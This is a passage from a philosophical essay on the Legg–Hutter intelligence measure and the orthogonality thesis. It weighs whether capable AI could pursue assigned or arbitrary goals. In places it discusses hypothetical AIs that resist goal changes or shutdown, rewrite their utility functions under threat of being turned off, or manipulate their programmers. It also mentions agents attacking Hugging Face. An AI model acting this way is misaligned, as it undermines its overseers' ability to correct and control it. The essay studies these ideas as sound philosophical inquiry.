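Legg and Hutter give an agent its goal the way animal trainers do, by rewarding certain behaviour. A builder could instead put the goal inside the agent, but then each agent would have a single permanent goal, and Legg and Hutter want to test the same agent on many. A tester could also explain the goal in words. That works rather well with today's language models but not well with a cat, and the measure has to cover even flies. With rewards, the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In a narrow sense that goal never changes,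 but the environment determines what earns reward, so the agent may have to win a game in one environment and solve a puzzle in the next.

Legg and Hutter introduce assigned goals at this point, though nothing in the ten definitions required them. "We need to be able to inform the agent of what the goal is," they write, and this need comes from testing the agent. An examiner gives every candidate the same exam for much the same reason, without believing that clever people have no questions of their own.

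Legg and Hutter consider an agent with no objective, or with no desire to affect its surroundings. They grant that it might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but say that nobody could observe this intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. That seems right about a machine that does nothing, but it doesn't apply to a machine that works hard at something the tester doesn't reward, because anyone watching could see its ability.

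### The formula

Scoring an agent in a single environment requires a way to compare early rewards with late ones. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 rounds the second is ahead, by about 936 to 900. The usual solution is to discount later rewards, but this requires choosing a discount factor, and with a factor of 0.95 per round an agent plans only about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter avoid the choice by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of an agent π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is then its expected total reward.

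Legg and Hutter also want the range of environments to be as wide as possible, so they include every environment that meets this condition and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, and equal weights would not add up to a finite total, so the weights have to differ. They give the most weight to simple environments.

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long irregular string usually has no program much shorter than itself. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, since a bit has two possible values, so the weight is 2^(−K(μ)). An environment with a K of 10 has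 a weight of about one thousandth.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. When an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. An answer of 58 would be marked wrong, although the formula fits the four numbers just as well. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that favour simple explanations will do better on average.

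Legg and Hutter require only that an intelligent agent do well on average. They imagine a man who points to $10 notes one at a time and hands each one over if the player says "Yes". By the thirteenth note, "Yes" is plainly the intelligent answer, even if the man secretly intends to shoot anyone who says it in that round. A less intelligent player who says "No" survives by luck.

The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is its value in each environment multiplied by that environment's weight, summed over all the environments:

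Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

A high score requires an agent to do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would get a very low score because it can only play chess. A simple learner that keeps a table of which action tends to bring reward after each observation would score higher. A learner that also looks two steps ahead would do better still. It could, for example, learn to use a playground slide where resting at the bottom brings a small reward every round, while climbing brings none until the agent slides down and gets a much larger one. Legg and Hutter agree with Deutsch that a chess program lacks general intelligence, but their reason is that it copes with only one environment, not that it can't decide to give up chess.

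Nobody can compute Υ exactly. There are infinitely many environments, and K is itself uncomputable, because confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program eventually produces, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter do not regard this as a fault in a definition. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, which is a good definition even though no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence meets it. A tester can also approximate Υ by trying an agent on a sample of environments. Legg and Joel Veness developed a practical test of this kind in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

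The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined several years earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possibility, with simpler ones more probable, and revises these probabilities as observations and rewards come in. Before each action it considers all the ways the future could go and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. This requires K, so no computer can run AIXI. (Researchers have interpreted part of its mathematics as a model of death, but nothing in Υ requires an agent to value its own survival.)

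AIXI, a pure maximiser of reward, scores highest on Υ because Legg and Hutter built the measure around it. Hutter had constructed an ordering of agents to reflect AIXI's equations, and he and Legg derived Υ from that ordering. AIXI's top score therefore does not show that the most intelligent agent possible is a pure maximiser of reward.

### A servant and a mapmaker

An invented example shows how the measure treats agents with aims of their own. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 4 bits (realistic ones would need far longer programs). The first rewards an agent for mapping unfamiliar ground, the second for delivering parcels and the third for winning a board game. A servant pursues whatever earns reward. A mapmaker is equally able and would earn as much as the servant in every environment if it tried, but it only wants to make maps.

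| Environment | K | Weight | Servant's V | Servant's weighted score | Mapmaker's V | Mapmaker's weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Parcels | 3 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| Board game | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.6 | 0.0375 | 0.1 | 0.00625 |
| Total Υ | | | | 0.3625 | | 0.24375 |

The servant scores 0.3625 and the mapmaker about 0.244, a third less. The two have the same abilities by assumption, so the whole difference comes from willingness. But someone who saw only the two values of Υ couldn't tell whether the mapmaker was unwilling to do parcels and board games or bad at them. Legg and Hutter mention a related problem, that tests on animals confound solving a task with learning what the task is.

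Citing these totals to show that servants are more intelligent than free agents would repeat Smith's argument in reverse. Υ measures how well an agent pursues its assigned reward, so an agent that pursues something else scores lower by definition.

However, the measure does not penalise an agent merely for having its own goals, because Υ depends on what an agent does and not on why. If the mapmaker delivered parcels and played board games to pay for ink, it could score just as well as the servant. Self-regard also makes no difference unless it changes the agent's behaviour. Of the three slave-like features, obedience comes closest to raising the score, but refusal lowers the score only if it loses reward.

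"Servant" may also be too reassuring a word for an agent that scores highly, because the formula contains a number to maximise but no master to please. A good servant would not abuse access to a master's money, but Legg and Hutter note that a perfect agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to a human taking drugs.

### Whose goal system

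Legg and Hutter admit that it is not quite accurate to make reward part of the environment, because the universe itself contains no rewards for particular agents. Strictly speaking, a reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and in humans this interpretation happens inside the person, as when it hurts to touch something hot. They write that "a more accurate framework" would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They include the goal system in the environment because this is enough for their purposes.

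Legg and Hutter were answering a different worry, about whether the universe could be expected to respect a limit on total reward. But once the goal system is separate, it could belong to the tester or to each agent. If it belongs to the tester, the numbers in the table stay the same. If each agent has its own, the mapmaker gets credit for the maps it makes while everyone else is delivering parcels, and may well score as high as the servant.

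If agents pursued their own goals in a test, their scores would not be comparable. An agent that only wanted to stay where it was could get full marks for doing nothing, and so could a stone if the tester attributed that goal to it. To correct for this, the tester would have to rate the difficulty of each goal, which is at least as hard as defining intelligence. This is a good practical reason to assign goals in a test, but it doesn't follow that intelligence itself consists in pursuing assigned goals.

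To measure ability alone, a tester could instead ask how well an agent *would* do if it wanted the reward. For the mapmaker, this might mean offering access to unmapped ground in return for parcels. The tester would then have to find out what the agent wants, and Υ was designed not to need that information.

### Look-up tables and flies

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes the Turing test by finding each of its replies in a gigantic table. It seems intelligent but only looks things up. Legg and Hutter accept that the same challenge applies to their measure, and a later proof makes the challenge precise. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that for any agent, a computable agent can get arbitrarily close to its score. The computable agent stores what the first agent would do for a fixed number of rounds, then repeats some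 arbitrary action. If the table covers enough rounds, the remaining rewards hardly affect the score. Such a table would be absurdly large. With 10 possible inputs per round, 20 rounds would already take about 10^20 entries.

Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" whether an agent works by a clever algorithm or an enormous table, so long as it can solve a huge range of problems. Consciousness and understanding likewise matter to them only if they affect performance. David Dowe had suggested excluding look-up tables from the Turing test by requiring a compressed representation of the subject. Legg and Hutter do not want the definition to require efficiency, so they also object to Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more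 intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

The reply is consistent, but it means that Υ can't be defended as a report of ordinary usage, since many people would refuse to call the table intelligent. Υ makes more sense as an explication, which departs from the everyday concept in some ways in order to be more exact and apply more broadly. The table also shows that an agent can have a high Υ without having any goal. It does not try to get reward, and it has no final goals, not even assigned ones. Sutton would say that it merely behaves. Yet its score can come as close to AIXI's as its size allows.

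The opposite complaint is that the one-sentence definition is too weak. A housefly finds food in kitchens, stables and woods, a fairly wide range of environments for an animal its size, yet few people would call it intelligent. This isn't much of a problem for Legg and Hutter, who wanted a scale that runs from flies to machines beyond human ability. A fly can have a low score on that scale, just as ice can have a temperature. The formula doesn't include a threshold for counting as intelligent, so anyone who wants the word to exclude flies has to add one.

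The philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith hold that no machine will ever reach human-level general intelligence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they reject the argument that a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does because brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable. Legg and Hutter had pointed out how their measure could bear on such a dispute. If someone proved an upper limit on Υ for feasible machines and found that humans exceed it, then humans must have some incomputable element that matters in practice. Leike and Hutter's proof narrows this possibility, because it shows that computable agents can come as close to the human score as one likes, whatever humans are made of. On this measure, humans could therefore have a real advantage only over machines of a practical size.

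### The choice of reference machine

K depends on the machine that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. It is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing it is like choosing a programming language. A program that is short in one language may be longer in another, but never by more than a fixed number of bits, because a translator can be added to the original program. The difference is harmless for many purposes, but K is an exponent in Υ, so a 30-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a billion.

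Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machines were simple. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that without such a restriction, any one environment can be made to dominate the measure. For example, one can build a reference machine on which the one-bit program "1" describes chess, while the programs for all other environments begin with a long row of zeros. Chess then has half of all the possible weight, and all other environments together have almost none. On that machine, Deep Blue would score close to the top of the scale.

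Leike and Hutter did something similar to AIXI. They chose a reference machine that makes AIXI expect "hell", meaning zero reward forever, as soon as it departs from a prescribed policy. AIXI then follows the policy as long as the reward is not too low, so it never discovers that departing from it would not lead to hell. Measured with an ordinary reference machine, this AIXI can score close to the minimum. Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that the measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria", but in 2015 Leike and Hutter called it entirely subjective.

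The formula alone therefore doesn't fix the ranking in the servant argument's invented example. The ranking also depends on which reference machine someone chooses, and a computable mapmaker would come close to the top on a suitable one. A person who chose a machine because it put servants or mapmakers first would learn nothing about intelligence from the result.

Nobody has found a principled way to pick a reasonable universal machine. Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation turned out to have no stable answer. Leike and Hutter considered requiring a short translator to and from some trusted machine, but someone would still have to choose the trusted machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness took a more practical approach and used a very small programming language called BF. It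 was the first and only language they tried, and the results stayed qualitatively the same when they modified it slightly. They describe this as one data point, which is fair.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that the measure's dependence on the choice of machine could be an advantage. For example, one could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess is easy to program. That may be useful, but a measure tuned to chess is no longer very universal. The machines in the proofs are contrived, and with ordinary programming languages Υ would probably rank a broad learner above Deep Blue, but it would be rash to rely on it for closer comparisons.

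### How much should simple environments count?

Even with an uncontroversial reference machine, someone could object to giving simple environments so much weight. Hibbard accepts Occam's razor as a reason to prefer shorter answers. But the programs in Υ are the questions, and longer programs are harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), Samuel Alexander makes the related complaint that an agent's score depends almost completely on how it does in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

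Some of this is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and only a finite amount of weight, so the weights have to shrink towards zero eventually. A complex environment can also be easy. Legg and Hutter give the example of an extremely complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing is perfect. Hibbard himself allows that one might want to weight environments by how likely they are to occur, which would favour the simple ones again.

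Equal weights would be worse. Hibbard considers a finite collection of environments in which no state ever recurs, and gives all those of the same size the same weight. He proves that every agent then gets exactly the same score, namely the average of the possible rewards. The reason is that for each environment that rewards an action in a given state, the collection contains another that is identical except that it pays something else at that point. Past experience is therefore no guide to what comes next, and cleverness has nothing to work with. (This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which some critics had brought against Υ. Legg and Hutter answer that it does not apply to them, because their weights are unequal.)

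A useful measure therefore has to favour some kinds of environment over others. Hibbard would write the environments in an ordinary programming language, with numerical quantities and limits on program length, to make them more like the physical world. He thinks a definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions people get from using their minds in that world. If so, the formula makes those intuitions precise but does not replace them.

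### Agents that seek punishment or ignore reward

Alexander and Hutter change the measure by letting rewards run from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward. Every agent then has a dual, which treats rewards as punishments and vice versa. On a suitably symmetric reference machine, the dual's score is exactly the negative of the original's, so an agent that is very good at getting itself punished scores as far below zero as its dual scores above it.

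That is odd if Υ measures intelligence, because the two agents are equally ingenious. Alexander and Hutter compare the punishment-seeker to someone who answers every question wrong on a true-false test, which is as hard as answering every question right. One could ignore the minus sign in such an agent's score. They note that this would fit better with Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. They don't choose between keeping the sign, which measures performance, and ignoring it, which measures how consistently an agent can push its reward to either extreme.

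Alexander and Hutter also prove that, on their symmetric machines, an agent that ignores rewards scores 0. Each environment has a twin that is identical except that every reward has the opposite sign. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way in both, so it loses in one whatever it gains in the other, and because the two have equal weight, the gains and losses cancel out. This result is sensible for the case they discuss, an agent that blindly repeats one action forever. But it holds equally for a mapmaker that explores whole continents and ignores its reward. The environment that rewards mapmaking has a twin that penalizes it, so the mapmaker also scores 0.

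A defender of Υ can accept this, because the measure is useful whatever it is called. Legg and Hutter point out that an agent with a high score would perform well in most simple and moderately complex environments, and would therefore be powerful and flexible technology. They call the measure "inherently meaningful" whether or not one considers it a measure of intelligence.

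## The case that intelligence is skill in the service of any goal

Legg and Hutter's formula works the same way whether the rewards stand for curing a disease or for stacking chairs. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) extends this separation of skill from goals to all possible minds, and calls it the orthogonality thesis. If the thesis is true, an AI could in principle be brilliant and want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The thesis also implies that a perfect servant could be brilliant, because doing what somebody else wants is one of the final goals an AI might have.

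### What Bostrom means by intelligence

In his paper, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", without claiming to have discovered the nature of intelligence. Someone can use this skill to run a hospital or to plan a robbery.

Bostrom keeps intelligence apart from rationality because some philosophers expect more of a rational agent than skill in pursuing its goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. Given a choice between agony next Tuesday and a slight headache on Wednesday, he picks the agony, though when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be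 excellent at planning. He could find a dentist who opens on Tuesdays, get a good price and book the most painful treatment for that day.

Bostrom makes a similar argument about morality. Suppose there are moral facts that any fully rational being would grasp and act on. A machine might lack the ability to grasp them, and so not be fully rational, but still plan flawlessly. His argument also doesn't depend on David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. Even if certain moral beliefs alone can motivate people, a machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or become very intelligent without ever forming them.

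He prefers the narrow notion because he wants to work out what different systems would do. People who live in the path of a missile gain nothing from hearing that its guidance system isn't fully rational. They need to know where it is heading and how well it steers. If designers succeed in giving a machine a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that a more intelligent machine will be more resourceful about it. Intelligence without any information about the goal gives us much less to go on. (Bostrom thinks it does support some predictions, for example that agents with very different final goals would have an instrumental reason to stay in existence.)

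His thesis allows a highly intelligent system to have any of the three slave-like features. He says explicitly that designers could build a machine that places no final value on its own survival, though his thesis also allows a highly intelligent machine that cares only about surviving.

A machine can have an assigned goal without being obedient. Bostrom argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its present final goals, since a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. A machine built to count sand would therefore have a reason to resist if its builder wanted it to count pebbles instead. An obedient machine would need a different final goal, something like "do whatever my owner currently asks", so that switching from sand to pebbles would change only its instrumental goals.

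### Armstrong's challenge

Bostrom argues for his thesis only briefly. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends at length the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He prefers the word "efficiency", which changes how the thesis sounds. It seems plausible that all rational beings of human design would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" of human design would accomplish the same task. Armstrong also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

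A change of wording is not an argument, because if great skill at planning did lead to moral insight, it would do so whatever we called it. But Armstrong also asks what someone who denies the thesis has to believe.

Suppose someone thinks that no highly intelligent being could have the final goal of creating as many lighthouses as possible. In Armstrong's terms, this means that no efficient algorithm with that goal could exist in the real world. It follows that a designer with unlimited intelligence and time, who wanted lighthouses and tried to build an efficient machine with the same goal, would fail. A human society would also fail, even if it had a million years to try and would be destroyed if it didn't succeed. No training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce such a machine. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

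Armstrong grants that the other claims on his list all follow from the first, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Somebody with a good argument for the first claim could accept the rest, just as mathematicians accept that a million years of searching won't turn up a largest prime number. There is independent evidence against one of the claims, however. Someone who denies that intelligence can serve any goal must also hold that a rich human society could not build lighthouses even if it badly wanted to, yet societies have put enormous talent into pyramids and cathedrals. Deutsch could reply that people build well partly because they can drop a project for a better one. Armstrong's challenge is therefore a bigger problem for those who think some goals are too silly for an intelligent being than for Deutsch, who objects to any fixed goal.

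Armstrong's theoretical example is AIXI, which would pursue any reward equally well but which nobody can run. For machines that people might really build, he starts from the range of human motives, which extends from those of saints to those of serial killers. He thinks people who could build a human-level AI could build one with any goal that a human has ever had.

People's instrumental goals are even more varied, and Armstrong describes a way to turn them into a machine's final goals. Someone with a gun to his head will fill in forms or push buttons in a complicated order, and will think hard about getting it right. Armstrong proposes to put the gunman and the victim into the same AI. The victim is the part that does the thinking, and the gunman can be a simple program that checks for progress and punishes or erases the rest of the AI if there is none.

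This AI is almost literally a slave, and it works only if the thinking part values most its own survival or something else the gunman controls. It obeys out of self-interest, like the conscript who wants to get home alive. Armstrong says the gun doesn't change the victim's intelligence or ability. Deutsch expects coerced minds to cope worse with surprises, so they disagree about a matter of fact.

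Armstrong's best argument about machines far beyond human ability involves an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen. If a superintelligent oracle were connected to a modest AI that wants lighthouses, the modest AI could ask what each available action would lead to and take the one that leads to the most lighthouses. Together they would be a superintelligent lighthouse builder. Anyone who accepts that the oracle is possible but denies that the combination is has to explain why good forecasts would help agents with some goals and not others. A more promising objection would be that nobody could build the oracle, perhaps because a machine cannot tell which facts are relevant to a question unless it already has values.

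### Where this side wins by definition

We can set out the case for the intelligent servant in the same form as Smith's argument against it:

1. Intelligence is skill at reaching goals, whoever sets them.
2. A slave-like system could be extremely skilled at reaching goals.
3. So a slave-like system could be extremely intelligent.

Line 1 is a stipulation, at least as Bostrom uses it. If "intelligence" means skill at reaching goals, then "highly intelligent servant" and "highly intelligent sand counter" are not contradictions in terms, and pointing out how stupid it is to count sand does not refute this. To that extent, this side wins by definition, exactly as Smith does.

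Line 2 is a claim about what machines could do. Unlike Smith's conclusion, it would still describe their abilities if everyone stopped using the word "intelligent".

A phrase can be free of contradiction even though nothing could fit it. "Fast green horse" makes sense because the definition of speed doesn't mention colour, but no horse is green. Whether an extremely capable machine could have a particular final goal is also a question about what can exist, and Armstrong needs the gunman and the oracle to answer it. He claims only that his arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for machines people could build.

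What people *will* build is a separate question. Bostrom says in a footnote that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but that giving a superintelligence the intended goal might not be easy in practice. Armstrong expects the first AIs to come from particular teams, whose methods will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis matters to these designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals.

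Many readers take it to mean more than that. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people slide from the claim that a clever machine *could* want anything to the claim that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. If they were independent, learning that a machine was brilliant would tell us nothing about what it probably wanted. In a small poll for the post, 14 of 16 people said that the thesis implies no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. (Some of them may have meant only that neither strictly implies the other. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose mere possibility.)

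The post is right that Bostrom and Armstrong show almost nothing about whether intelligence and goals are statistically independent. Nearly all developers want machines whose goals suit people, and that alone could produce a strong correlation between the two in practice. A machine might also be unable to model social life well without acquiring some sense of social responsibility. Bostrom himself thinks an AI that counts sand would be easier to create than one with human values, which is a claim about which goals are likely. So we can't infer from the thesis whether the most capable machines will be servants, just as Smith can't infer from his definition that they will revolt.

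### The exceptions

Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if we take it literally, because some goals are about intelligence itself. An agent that wants above all to be less efficient won't stay efficient for long, and it's hard to see how it could have become efficient. He also excludes goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that the agent needs twenty years to consult. Bostrom makes similar exceptions, and adds that a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex motivations. The thesis still allows impossible goals. A machine could try to disprove a basic law of logic, and would soon realise that it had to look for an inconsistency in logic, as mathematicians have occasionally done.

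None of this rules out servants in general. "Do what my owner wants" is a short instruction even if the owner's wants are complicated, because the machine can learn them as it goes. An owner who wanted a stupid servant would be an exception.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, find more exceptions among agents that have to deal with others. They imagine an AGI that wants only paperclips. Its programmers are likely to turn it off, and they won't believe a promise to look after them, because the AGI would have no reason to keep the promise once it stopped fearing them. It therefore rewrites its utility function, which scores possible outcomes by how much it wants them, to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires. Later it makes its code easier to read so that people can see the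 change is real. It expects to make more paperclips this way. Because of the change, it no longer wants to turn everybody into paperclips when it eventually has the power to do so.

An AGI without serious rivals would have no need to change its utility function. At the other extreme, Miller and colleagues imagine many evenly matched AGIs, where the slightest disadvantage is fatal. Each would gain from becoming a more trustworthy ally or a more frightening enemy, and they might all end up with almost the same utility function, having given up nearly everything they originally cared about.

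These cases count against what the paper calls the strong orthogonality thesis, which says that in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. They don't affect the weak thesis, which says only that more or less every pairing of an intelligence level with a final goal is compatible in *some* environment. Armstrong's claim about what can exist is much closer to the weak thesis.

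The paperclip story also blurs the line between assigned goals and goals of one's own. The AGI chose the goal of satisfying its programmers itself, after thinking about it, and most people don't choose their goals so deliberately. But the AGI chose it out of fear of being turned off and for the sake of making paperclips, a goal somebody else had given it. Those who think that intelligence requires self-chosen final goals would have to decide whether the goal of satisfying its programmers qualifies.

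### Loosemore on machines that are too literal

Many stories about orthogonality feature a machine that causes a catastrophe by following its instructions exactly. Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, considers these machines incoherent. One of them, told to make people happy, forces everyone onto a dopamine drip. He says most people would take this as a sign of insanity if a person suggested it, and he finds the definition of intelligence that allows a superintelligence to suggest it "strange". Hibbard had similarly objected to an imaginary AI that is clever enough to control a galaxy but fills it with tiny smiley faces because it can't tell them from human faces.

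A defender of orthogonality can answer that the AI might know the difference and still want smileys. Knowing what the programmers meant is a matter of prediction, which Bostrom's definition covers, but whether the AI cares about what they meant depends on its final goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented the smiley example, accuses his critics of imagining a ghost in the machine, a sensible agent that reads over its own code and decides to do something better.

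Loosemore replies that this doesn't take a ghost, only some extra code that makes the AI check its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky had already considered this, and worried that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore reasonably asks why it wouldn't check with them before the rewiring, and concludes that a trivial change in the order of the AI's directives would prevent the disaster. But this conclusion supports Bostrom, because if reordering its directives can make a dangerous AI considerate without making it more intelligent, then its intelligence did not determine what it wanted.

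Loosemore has a better point about engineering. He thinks the literal-minded machine belongs to one style of design, in which the AI reasons with explicit logical statements and never doubts its conclusions. An AI as intelligent as its makers would know that its concepts are vague and that its reasoning sometimes goes wrong, so it ought to treat their protests as a sign of error. He notes that nobody has built a general intelligence in the rigid style, whereas the roughly seven billion people alive when he wrote were all examples of the flexible style.

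This works well for errors about facts. An AI that wants people to be happy but has a bad theory of happiness should listen when they object to the drip. An AI that wants smileys has no such error to correct, and learns from the protests only that people want something else. Engineers have to examine the machines to find out which of the two a given training method will produce.

### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

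Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for skill at reaching given goals, which they call instrumental intelligence, but they object to how people use it in the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. That argument also assumes that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. To support this premise, people imagine a mind like ours that greatly outperforms us in virtually every domain. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, and they expect that such a mind could reflect on its goals and revise them, as humans do. If they are right, the standard argument shifts between two meanings of "intelligence", as people do when they conclude from Smith's definition that a slave-like machine can't do much.

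They argue that using a single meaning throughout doesn't rescue the argument. If "intelligence" is instrumental in both premises, superintelligence already exists in programs that play chess and Go, and they ask how a program that knows nothing beyond its board would endanger anyone. If "intelligence" is general in both, the orthogonality thesis conflicts with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result.

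But that fact about humans isn't enough to refute the thesis that an intelligent agent *can* have a foolish final goal. Its defenders need only some possible agents that reflect and then carry on as before, and plenty of people do that. Müller and Cannon say that the thesis rules out any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, but it requires only that reflection need not lead every intelligent agent to better goals.

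Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why reflection might change so little. Suppose a superintelligent paperclip maker considers preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for deciding which goal is better is the number of paperclips. Keeping the old goal will usually result in more paperclips, so it does. The exceptions involve bargains and threats. For example, a stronger AI might offer it 10^17 paperclips for changing its goal and threaten to destroy every paperclip it comes across if the paperclip maker refuses.

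Müller and Cannon also asked why a superintelligent Go player should be able to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, but not that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. Häggström answers that it can consider both ideas, but considering an idea doesn't mean accepting it. Greater intelligence, for example, makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. For an agent that cares only about Go, he says, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", so it is false that killing everyone is bad if the number of wins stays the same.

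That answer assumes that "bad" has no meaning independent of the agent's goal, as Häggström recognises. For his answer to fail, he says, there would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and knowing them would have to make the agent act accordingly. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but doesn't claim to have ruled it out.

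The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maker couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips and switch. Häggström replied that if it did, maximising paperclips had never been its final goal, and it must have wanted something like "paperclips, until I find something worthier". By that reasoning, nobody could ever observe an intelligent machine giving up its final goal for a better one, because any machine that appeared to do so would be said to have had another goal all along. Häggström concedes "a bit of circularity" here. This is the second place where the any-goal side wins by definition, which is as empty as insisting that a servant who can do everything still isn't really intelligent.

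The claim becomes testable again if researchers identify the machine's goal beforehand. They could start with Armstrong's informal criterion, under which something is an agent's goal if the agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals. Researchers could then increase the machine's abilities and see whether it still makes ice cream.

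### Heylighen on values and relevance

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that intelligence can't be separated from values in the way Bostrom separates them. In living things, he says, knowledge and values evolved together because both serve survival. Values filter what an animal perceives according to what is relevant to it, so the animal doesn't form a neutral picture of its surroundings and then consult its preferences. A bitter taste, for example, is both unpleasant and a prediction that the food will make the animal ill. Eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignore the background.

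An agent without these filters can't examine everything that might matter, which AI researchers call the frame problem. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player would have to consider some 4 × 10^88 sequences. There are 10^2000 ways to write a 500-word answer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Heylighen thinks an AI that judged everything by its effect on paperclip production would never make progress. If it tried to eliminate every obstacle, it would have to plan for hurricanes, rust, nesting birds and termites, and replacing wood with metal to stop the termites would bring more rust.

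Heylighen says language models avoid the problem because they learned from human writing which next steps are plausible, and learned the writers' values in the process. If a user asks one to maximise paperclip production, it will not suggest human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

He does not side with Smith, however. He calls the programs remarkably intelligent, and also "allotelic", meaning that their goals come from others, in this case their users. He sees no drive for self-preservation in them and describes them as selected for submissiveness. On his account, then, these intelligent programs have all three slave-like features to some degree. He objects only to the idea that a servant could be so intelligent without also absorbing a great many human values.

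The figure of 10^88 chess sequences supports Heylighen's argument less than it seems to. AlphaZero played superbly without examining that many, because it used learned judgements about positions to choose which sequences to examine. Heylighen can fairly say that shortcuts for chess don't carry over to the rest of life. But his argument counts against machines that try to calculate everything, which a machine with one final goal and many learned shortcuts doesn't do.

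A sense of relevance also doesn't settle what an agent ultimately wants. A poisoner and a toxicologist need to notice most of the same facts about arsenic. Heylighen considers it highly unlikely that the texts used to train language models include plans for murder, but detective fiction contains such plans. After the models have learned from text, developers also train them further and can reward them for results that few of the original writers had in mind. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so even though they had presumably learned from a great deal of human writing.

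His argument is more convincing as a claim about likelihood. Machines that learn from human writing will probably pick up many human values along with the facts, so their abilities and values are unlikely to be statistically independent. The stronger claim, that ability and values cannot be separated, needs a harder test. Researchers could train a capable language model towards a harmless but pointless goal that hardly any writer has endorsed, and measure whether it gets worse at everything else.

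## The case that the dispute is only about a word

Researchers could run that experiment and publish the result without using the word "intelligence". Some people think both sides of the argument about slave-like machines should also drop the word and say what they expect machines to do. On this view, if both sides expect the same things, they should stop arguing.

### Turing's replacement

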